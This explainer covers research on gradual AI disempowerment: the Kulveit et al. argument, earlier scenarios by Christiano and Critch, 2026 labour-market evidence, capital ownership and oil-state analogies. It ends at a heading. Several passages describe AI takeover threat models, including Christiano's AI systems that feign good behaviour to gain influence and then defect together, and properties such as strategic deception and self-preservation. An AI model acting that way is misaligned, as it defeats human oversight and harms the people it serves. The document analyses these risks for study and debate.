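# Warnings of a gradual AI takeover: how the arguments work, where researchers disagree and how the news has covered them

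## What the warning says and how it differs from a sudden takeover

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which people lose influence, step by step, over the economy, the state and culture because artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in each. It could happen without any AI system seizing power or any person intending it. Six researchers set out the idea under that name in January 2025. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argued that the process could leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Most earlier warnings about AI described a sudden takeover, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people to gain control.

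An imaginary furniture maker illustrates how people could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover. The firm gives an AI system the job of choosing its suppliers. The system finds cheaper timber, but a rival has done the same and cut its prices, so the firm would lose customers if it went back to human buyers. A year later, the same competitive pressure leads the firm to let AI hire its staff. Then the directors notice that the AI's investment plans are better than their own, and that competitors have usually acted by the time a board meeting ends, so they start approving plans without reading them. Each step made commercial sense, and the directors still have all their legal authority. But to take back control of strategy, they would have to replace managers who have left, and shareholders would have to accept losses while the new managers learned.

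Kulveit and colleagues list suppliers, hiring and investment among the decisions that businesses may pass to AI, and they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. A handoff gives AI the authority to make decisions, not only to advise, but it is not yet disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep real decision rights, workable replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The furniture maker, for example, could have kept a few staff practised in buying. The warning is that doing so would put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that nearly every other firm, ministry and army would face the same pressure.

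### What each scenario assumes

The two scenarios require different abilities from AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists two requirements for the kind of loss of control researchers discuss most often: some AI systems must be able to undermine human control, which would take abilities well beyond those of systems at the time, and they must use those abilities, either by design or because of a technical fault. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) breaks this down into eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself without help. It examines 19 studies and rates the evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so the rating is well out of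 date for the strongest current systems.

Gradual disempowerment requires AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people, but the AI needs no talent for deception or escape. This is also a large assumption, since Kulveit and colleagues include decision-making, art and companionship along with ordinary jobs. But the process could start before AI reaches that point. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, workers will probably first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work moves away from what people want even though people are still doing it.

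The scenarios also differ in what the AI is trying to do. In a sudden takeover, AI systems typically pursue a goal that nobody intended, and they gather resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal. In the gradual scenario, the AI may be doing its job. The furniture maker's purchasing system is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it answers to want, in this case the directors. It may still serve the timber workers or the public badly. Calling a system aligned therefore explains little without saying whom it is aligned with. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to institutions, and call an economy aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want.

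Speed is the most obvious difference but perhaps the least important. In a sudden takeover, a jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems quickly leaves people unable to respond. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no such jump. They give no timetable, and "gradual" refers more to the lack of a decisive moment than to a number of years.

Official definitions can cover both gradual and sudden loss of control. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition doesn't mention motive or speed. According to Uuk and colleagues, the 2025 edition separates active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight, from passive loss of control, in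 which people delegate decisions because of competitive pressure or trust until the decisions become too complex or opaque to supervise. The furniture maker's loss is passive. Uuk and colleagues assessed only the active kind, so their rating isn't evidence for or against gradual disempowerment.

Power concentration is a separate worry, in which a small group of people gains control through AI. In gradual disempowerment, even company directors and government ministers lose control.

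### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies serve people today, using coffee as an example. In a rich country, a person can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a long supply chain running, mostly out of self-interest. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because her own work is useful to someone. This is implicit influence, which people have because institutions cannot run without their work, taxes or consent. She also has explicit influence, which she uses on purpose when she boycotts a brand, pays extra for beans grown in a way she approves of, goes on strike or votes.

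Suppose machines take over growing, shipping and brewing the coffee, and the customer's job as well. Coffee is still available and may be cheaper, but she no longer earns a wage. Unless she has income from the state or from shares, the businesses that supply coffee have no reason to serve her. Her explicit influence shrinks too, because an employer loses nothing when people whose work nobody needs go on strike, and a seller loses little when people with little to spend join a boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more in the economy than explicit influence, and is easier to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

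The full argument has five premises and a conclusion. In paraphrase, with the kind of claim in brackets:

1. Economies, states and cultures now broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it. (Empirical.)
2. People keep them that way through explicit influence and through implicit influence. (Empirical.)
3. If these systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. (A conditional forecast.)
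4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do. (Empirical about the rewards, a forecast about AI.)
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. Money can buy influence over regulation, for example, and the regulation can then bring in more money. (Empirical about the links, a forecast about their effect.)
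6. Therefore, if the systems drift further from human wishes, and especially if they drift together, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might become unable even to sustain themselves. (A forecast.) That would be an existential catastrophe. (A value judgement.)

The argument's empirical premises are its strongest part. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and that the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. An economy with those proportions depends on people as both workers and buyers. Kulveit and colleagues also keep their first premise modest by measuring institutions only against what people want, leaving aside whether the institutions are just.

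The list omits two claims that the conclusion needs. The first is a prediction that AI will displace people. The claims about weakening influence and about disempowerment are both conditional on this, and the case for it comes from a separate argument about the kind of competition that trapped the furniture maker. The second is that the loss of influence will be permanent. If people lost influence for thirty years and then won it back, that would be a disaster, but not an existential one. Sienicki and Sienicki make this step explicit. In their version, the transfer of authority to AI erodes human agency, and the disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost every realistic means of restoring that agency. So a person can accept all five premises and still expect no catastrophe, because she thinks human work will stay valuable or because she expects voters to reverse course in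 time.

The conclusion also covers two different futures. In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as before, or grow richer, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. Almost everyone would agree that the second is terrible, but calling the first a catastrophe requires a judgement about how much it matters that people are in charge.

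### Existential catastrophe and p(doom)

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Writers usually take this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. Kasirzadeh (2024) follows him in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, counting any "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They accept that permanently disempowered humans could still survive and prosper materially, so a gradual takeover can count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

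People in the field often express their worry as p(doom), their own estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. They disagree about what "doom" includes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) explains that some people mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two researchers who expect the same future, a rich world that people no longer control, could therefore report very different figures.

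Even when people agree on a definition, a single probability doesn't show how much the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. She knows that at least one face in six has a star and that as many as four could, because three are unseen. If asked for the probability of a star, she might reasonably say one in three, based on the faces she has seen. Similarly, Lohn shows that a p(doom) of 25% could come from a person with firm evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe, or from a person who is 99.6% ignorant and whose little evidence splits one part for catastrophe to three against. He suggests asking people to rate the strength of the evidence for the outcome separately from the strength of the evidence against it.

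### Where the idea came from

*What failure looks like*, published in March 2019 by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave an influential early version of the warning. Christiano (2019) described a slower failure that starts from measurement, which he called "going out with a whimper", and rejected the idea of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured over a short period, such as reducing reported crimes, and much worse at pursuing the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. As AI takes over more of the work of running society, the measurable goals displace the goals behind them. Police forces create a false sense of security, and investors grow richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect.

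Christiano also described how a gradual loss of control could lead to a sudden one, so the two scenarios are not strict alternatives. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only as long as doing so helps them gain it. Once society could no longer run without these systems, many of them could stop cooperating at the same time during a war or a natural disaster. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he added that people might not be able to turn back after delegating work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way of getting it done and the AI workers could stop them from trying.

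Christiano was writing about a world that had failed to make AI do what its users intend. In a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch argued that aligning individual AI systems might not be enough. He gave several versions of one story. In the first, companies automate their managers, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, until even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". In the second, companies automate engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep pace, and countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies. Every version ends with the machines using up resources that people need to live.

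Critch argued that competition pushes events in the same direction no matter who takes each step, so removing one company or AI system changes little, while easing the competition might change a lot. He told both fast and slow versions of the story and asked readers not to dwell on the speed. The stories show that many parties could contribute to a disaster without any one of them being the culprit, but they don't show that real events would converge in this way, because Critch chose the endings.

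Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defined the contrast between sudden and slow more formally. A decisive risk, in her terms, comes from a single superintelligent system whose effects spread through every part of society and accelerate in one direction. Her example is the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes the world to do it. An accumulative risk comes from many AI systems that each do limited damage in one area. The damage interacts, society becomes less able to recover, and eventually a shock makes it collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have weakened institutions when a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Her main contribution was to connect existential risk with the harms that AI ethicists study, which many people had treated as a separate and less important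 subject.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. Interconnection explains how a crisis could become global but not why recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the pandemic.

Her accumulative risk ends in a collapse, while the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* may not, though people sometimes treat the two as the same idea. In the second scenario, the economy can keep growing and governments can keep working without needing people. Kulveit and colleagues added to the earlier accounts by identifying implicit influence as what people stand to lose, and by claiming that it could fade in the economy, the state and culture together. A version of their paper, titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from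 Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts count only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, when history suggests that people would organise, fight over the technology and sometimes reverse its course. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, though largely to explain how each could fail. They say much less about the conditions under which resistance has worked.

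## How people could lose economic influence when AI does the work

The economic argument behind the coffee example is that as AI does more of the work, employers pay out less in wages, so people have less to spend and businesses make more of what other buyers want.

Kulveit and colleagues start from a US labour share of about 60% and US consumer spending of about 70% of output, both based on data from 2024 or earlier. The labour figure is the less reliable of the two. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed a long-steady labour share as one of his "stylised facts", but some official US measures have drifted down since about 2000, long before today's AI. A further fall would therefore not prove by itself that AI was the cause.

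Wages also don't fund all consumer spending. If workers spent all their pay, they would buy only 60% of output, while consumers buy 70%. The rest of the money already comes from dividends, pensions, state benefits and borrowing. Households could keep spending while wages fell if this other income grew, and much of the dispute is about who would receive it.

Somebody buys whatever an economy produces, so if households buy a smaller share, businesses and governments buy a larger one. That can be harmless, as when a bakery buys an oven to make bread for people. The argument that people would lose economic influence this way depends on AI-run businesses continuing to buy chips, power and services from one another with no household as the final customer. In the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, almost all economic activity serves AI operations, including calculations that people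 cannot understand, while the growth figures look excellent.

Wages could rise for years before any of this happened, so healthy wages early on wouldn't show whether people were going to lose economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified curve, inspired by simulations that the economists Korinek and Suh published in 2024. On the curve, pay climbs while AI takes over tasks, then collapses before AI has taken the last one. Pay rises at first because the work that only people can do is scarce. While AI can't yet operate on patients, for example, cheap AI help with scans and paperwork lets a surgeon treat more of them, and her time becomes worth more. Once only a few tasks still need people, everyone who wants a job competes for them, and no employer will pay a person much more than a machine costs.

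Economists have a standard reason to expect that people would still have work even if AI were better at it. There is no fixed amount of work, and it can make sense to leave a task to a slower worker if the faster one has something better to do (the principle of comparative advantage). On the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted the principle but said that the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they produce. He pointed out that nobody hires 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour, though the law also forbids it. The host, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do the work for less than the cost of feeding a person, in offices that run too fast for people to keep up. Both arguments assume that AI is plentiful as well as capable. If computing power stayed scarce, people would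 keep the jobs that weren't worth using it on.

### Why employers would switch

Competition pushed the imaginary furniture maker into handing decisions to AI. Duvenaud thinks the same pressure would come from professional standards as well as prices. If machines performed surgery more safely than people, a hospital that let a human surgeon operate would look reckless, even if everyone was fond of human surgeons.

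Kulveit and colleagues add three more pressures, including that AI is easier to scale than a human workforce and more lightly regulated. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night and update every copy at once, whereas each new doctor must train for years. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer businesses that can expand without hiring. An employer who hires a clerk must also follow rules on minimum pay and safety and make social security contributions, while few comparable costs apply to software. This regulatory pressure looks the easiest to remove, since legislators created the difference and could change it.

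The remaining pressure, falling investment in human skills, can start before AI is able to do the job. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to learn it, and an agency that expects the same has less reason to train her. A few years later there are fewer good translators, so AI faces weaker competition. Duvenaud expects investors to eventually ask why they should put money into universities at all. Many firms train people in junior jobs, so a fall in junior hiring would be an early sign of this process if AI were the cause.

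### What the labour market showed in 2026

Junior hiring has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records from ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI language models could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, while employment in the other three rose about 10%. The study's headline figure is that young workers' employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

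Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no economy-wide displacement.

They do not say that AI caused the gap. The evidence for an AI explanation is that the gap has widened from 15% in the July 2025 data, long after interest rates peaked, and that it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. But some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a smaller one. The sample also includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, and large firms are overrepresented. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a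 summary of the work, adds that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

Critics have proposed causes for the gap other than AI. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson answered, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A cause that faded after the pandemic is unlikely to explain a gap that keeps growing, but a lasting cause other than AI could still explain it.

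A second US estimate compares white-collar employment with its earlier growth trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that works on retraining. Its researchers extended the trend from 2005 to 2019 and projected about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. About 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. Employers would have added the other 800,000 or so if growth had followed the trend. The rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

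The size of this gap depends on which years the researchers use to set the trend, and they say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject, since its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that these industries account for more than 40% of US output and about 20% of employment, and that their output had kept growing for three years while their workforce shrank. Rising output with fewer workers fits the disempowerment argument more closely than job losses alone would, but ordinary productivity growth produces the same pattern. Farming also went through this change, and the people who left the farms found other work.

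France has a similar pattern in hiring but not in total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could most easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer places to fill, so hiring can fall without reducing the number of jobs. The US payroll data are more worrying because the number of young people in exposed jobs fell too.

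Two American studies of new graduates reached different results that could both be right. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in national survey data for June to August 2026, either against earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. However, they averaged over all recent graduates, most of whom did not study the most exposed subjects, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. The working paper attributes part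 of the fall in earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors.

The evidence on pay conflicts more directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of young workers they employed rather than base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) instead estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most, and no detectable effect on employment. It covered 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok both work for the investment firm Apollo, and they averaged over workers of all ages, which could hide a loss of junior jobs. Their result still matters here because the argument about lost influence depends on what people earn, and wages could shrink as a share of national income even if everybody stayed in work.

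All of this evidence concerns the first link. It is consistent with the early stages of a gradual loss of economic influence, but also with a normal technological change that is hard on one generation of office workers. The core white-collar industries employ only about 22% of American workers, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). None of these studies measures whether businesses are turning away from households as customers, or who owns the machines. A sustained fall in both the labour share and consumer spending's share of output would be much stronger evidence of a loss of economic influence, particularly if experienced workers were also doing worse.

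### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000, after inflation, while its population stays the same and its labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, even though the economy is ten times larger. Whether people end up richer or poorer overall depends on who owns the capital (the machines, buildings, land and software) that earns the other 950.

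| Who owns the capital | People's wages | People's income from capital | Total | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: people own all of it | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100% |
| After: people own all of it | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 100% |
| After: people own a fifth of it | 50 | 190 | 240 | 24% |
| After: people own none of it | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5% |

People who keep a fifth of the capital have more than twice the income they started with, but their share of the economy's income has fallen from all of it to less than a quarter. Under this kind of relative disempowerment, they could live very comfortably while most of the world's land, energy and industry went to purposes they had no part in choosing. Kulveit and colleagues think prosperity might keep people from noticing the change.

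People who own nothing have half their former income. Whether this amounts to absolute disempowerment depends on what that income will buy. Entertainment might cost almost nothing, but food and housing need land and energy. If AI-run businesses could earn more from the same land and energy, they would bid up the price. Businesses might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need.

Duvenaud expects this stage to come late, after a long and pleasant period in which services get cheaper and people live in the equivalent of luxury apartments. Trouble begins once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or power runs short. Wiblin objected that people would surely have reserved part of the Earth for themselves by then, and that this would cost very little to an economy that could expand into space. Duvenaud asked who could make that promise for everyone. A city with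 one government might protect the forest next to it, but if the city grows house by house, somebody always gains from clearing the next plot.

The table also treats "people" as one owner, so it doesn't show power concentration. If a thousandth of the population owned all the capital, people as a group would still receive the full 1,000, but nearly everyone would be living on a share of 50.

### The objection that people will own the capital

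Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how people might use AI to seize power, argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the economic case fails because people already own the capital. He accepts that wages will disappear, but he expects people to keep their capital unless something takes it from them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. The owners don't need to understand the new economy, because they can have AI invest for them, much as savers now use fund managers. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital, but he does not expect humanity as a whole to lose it.

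He also noticed a gap in the argument from competition. Competition gives an owner a reason to let AI run her business, perhaps with no oversight, but not to let it keep the profits. The furniture maker's directors stopped reading the investment plans, but the dividends still went to the shareholders.

Duvenaud's first answer is that many people cannot invest in the businesses that matter. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic, xAI and most other big AI companies were private at the time, so an ordinary person who foresaw the boom had no direct way to invest in it, even though nobody had planned to exclude her. He compared such people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had land and political connections but still missed most of the new wealth. A stock market listing lets ordinary investors in, but only after the early gains have gone to others.

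A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the rules on private investment would hinder an AI system at least as much as a person with an AI adviser. Private companies make some people richer than others, but it is hard to see how they would make AI richer than people. Davidson drew the same conclusion, and he seems to be right, since the aristocrats lost their position to other people.

Kulveit raised a harder problem for Davidson when he replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true, so a switch from wages to dividends changes nothing. The switch doesn't make expropriation any more likely, but it does make a loss much harder to recover from. As Duvenaud explained in the interview, a person who loses all her savings can now start again by working, and nobody can easily confiscate her capacity to work. Without a labour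 market, a single expropriation, fraud or bad investment could permanently leave her with nothing.

Kulveit also doubts that owning something on paper means controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that it took rebellions and the execution of Charles I to strip English monarchs of their powers. If the comparison holds, people losing control of their capital would probably notice, and some would fight.

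So for AI to end up with the wealth, something other than competition has to transfer it. Davidson suggested two ways this could happen. Governments might let AI systems own property and earn wages, or AI systems that manage people's money might serve their owners badly, which raises the separate question of whether aligned AI would solve the problem. Duvenaud thinks AI systems will probably gain some form of legal personhood eventually, because he finds it hard to believe that the most productive and persuasive beings in an economy would remain without rights forever. Davidson answers that governments could still tax AI wages at more than half and give the money to people. He adds that because companies could create new AI workers so quickly, competition among those workers might push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. A critic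 in the same discussion objected that competition also pushes down companies' profits, yet some companies still grow enormous.

### How fast a small share could grow

Suppose that AI systems come to direct 1% of all wealth for purposes other than their owners', and that this wealth grows three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. With continuous compounding, the AI-directed share after t years is e^(0.03t) divided by 99 + e^(0.03t), or about 4% after 50 years and 48% after 150. The result depends heavily on the growth advantage.

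| Growth advantage per year | Share after 50 years | Share after 150 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | Never |
| 1 point | 2% | 4% | 460 |
| 3 points | 4% | 48% | 153 |
| 5 points | 11% | 95% | 92 |

Both sides can find some support in these numbers. With a three-point advantage, AI's share could grow from negligible to only small over a person's lifetime, which would give governments decades to respond but little reason to hurry. If AI has no advantage, as Davidson's argument implies, its share would not change.

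However, AI-run businesses could gain an advantage even if everyone earned the same return. Wealth grows at the rate of return minus whatever the owner spends. People without wages have to live off their capital, and if they spend 3% of it a year while AI-run businesses reinvest everything, that alone produces the three-point difference. Large owners can avoid this because they can live on a small fraction of their return, which small owners can't do. At a 7% return, a woman with $500,000 who spends $35,000 a year uses up her entire return, so her wealth doesn't grow. If total wealth grows by 5% a year, her share of it halves about every 14 years. A man with $50 million can spend ten times as much as she does and his wealth will still grow by more than 6% a year. This supports Davidson's forecast of concentration, but it weakens his suggestion that the human share as a whole would stay constant,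 since rich people's saving would have to make up for everyone else's spending.

Davidson sketches a remedy in which the state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require by law that they invest it and spend only the yearly interest. Everyone would then have an income without a new round of redistribution each year. But by the same arithmetic, if people spent all the interest, their holdings would never grow, and their share of a growing economy would shrink towards nothing. The plan therefore protects people against absolute disempowerment much better than against relative disempowerment. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest enough to match the economy's growth, which could take most of the interest if the economy were growing fast.

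Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would rather protect employment than replace wages with payments. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposes using revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services, because a tight job market gives workers a choice of employers and more bargaining power. Such jobs would preserve some of the influence that people would lose if they relied on payments, since a strike by nurses, for example, would still disrupt care. But the jobs would depend on the government being willing to keep funding them after it no longer needed most people's work.

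## How governments could stop depending on their citizens

Voters could presumably make a government keep paying for jobs like the ones Sperling proposes, but Duvenaud thinks elections protect people less than they seem to. He told 80,000 Hours that Western governments have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed their citizens, and because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. Citizens have implicit influence over a state because it needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers, and AI could remove that need without anyone changing a law.

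### What states need people for

The US federal government raised about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. A third of it came from payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, and just over half from individual income tax. Income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains, but if 60% of it came from wages, taxes on work supplied nearly two-thirds of all federal revenue. Corporate income tax supplied about 9%.

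If wages shrank, a government could tax capital instead and collect far more revenue than before. The table below uses the earlier example of an economy that grows from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fall from 60 to 50, with made-up tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on income from capital.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 15 |
| Tax on income from capital | 6 | 142.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 157.5 |
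| Share of revenue from work | 75% | 10% |

Revenue would grow more than sixfold, and a general strike would hardly reduce it. The government would still depend on whoever owned the capital. If a few large companies owned most of it, ministers would have much more reason to listen to those companies than to anyone else.

Governments have also needed people to fight. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, although the campaign for a wider vote was much older than the war. Soldiers can refuse orders. Duvenaud points out that if somebody claims on the radio today to be the new president, people can ring the soldiers they know and ask whether it's true. They couldn't do that if a few administrators controlled a robot army. Davidson, in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, counted more than 200 successful military coups in the second half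 of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. He warned that AI could introduce new weaknesses into armed forces, so mature democracies might not continue to avoid coups as well as they have.

Even a dictator needs officials. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, and even more informers, to watch a population of about 16 million. Any of them could have leaked information, stalled or resigned. AI that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with a small staff. In ordinary government, Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and to leave much of the implementation to AI. A benefits officer who thinks a rule is cruel can apply it generously or tell a newspaper about it, but automating her job would remove that check.

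The need for workers gives governments a reason to pay for schools and hospitals and to let people move around freely. Duvenaud believes the economy's need for workers made Canada's COVID lockdowns shorter than its health officials wanted. This is a weak example because vaccines and public anger also pushed ministers to reopen.

These needs would probably disappear at different times. Software can already do a lot of office work, while replacing infantry would require robots that can handle mud and stairs, so a government might manage without most of its clerks years before it could manage without its soldiers. The people it still needed could bargain with it, though perhaps only for their own benefit.

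### The comparison with oil states

In some countries, the government already gets most of its income from sources other than its citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses these countries to predict what AI would do to the rest. The title comes from an earlier essay of the same name by Drago and adapts the term "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others at raising ordinary people's living standards.

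Drago and Laine argue that a government's incentives depend on where its money comes from. A government funded by taxes collects more when its people become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools, keep the courts reliable and tolerate criticism. A government funded by oil needs only to extract and export the oil, and can neglect everything else. If AI did the work, governments would tax the companies that owned or used it, and educating people would no longer pay for itself. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still prefer human teachers, but doubt that anyone with money would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

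They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI won't run out and could replace the people who run the state as well as those who fund it.

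Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. According to Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center, many studies propose that resource income lets a government avoid taxing its people, who then have less reason to demand that it answer to them. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But many of the oil exporters were autocracies before they found oil. A decade later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil had made them more autocratic. Ross and a colleague, Jørgen Andersen, replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect most of the profit.

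If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. The leading American AI developers are private companies, so the better comparison may be with the decades when foreign oil companies kept most of the profit. The danger would then come as much from companies buying influence over governments as from governments no longer needing taxpayers.

Economists separately debate whether oil damages the rest of an economy. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, denies that rising oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, and cites Norway, Chile and Australia. He could be right even if oil money does make governments less accountable.

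Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and had both been under autocrats since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. On this account, Oman's government didn't need taxes from its people, but they still had influence because it had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot most plots early and put down an uprising with autonomous drones.

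Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country has remained one of the most democratic in the world. They cite 2019 research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. A strong democracy may not always be enough, though. As Davidson notes, Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez came to power and began removing the checks on his authority, and it had oil throughout.

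Norway is only a partial test of the argument, however, because its government still depends on its citizens. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still staff its hospitals, ministries and army. Norway's history suggests that a good government can handle a windfall, but there is no example yet of how a government behaves when it needs very few people.

### Citizens as a burden

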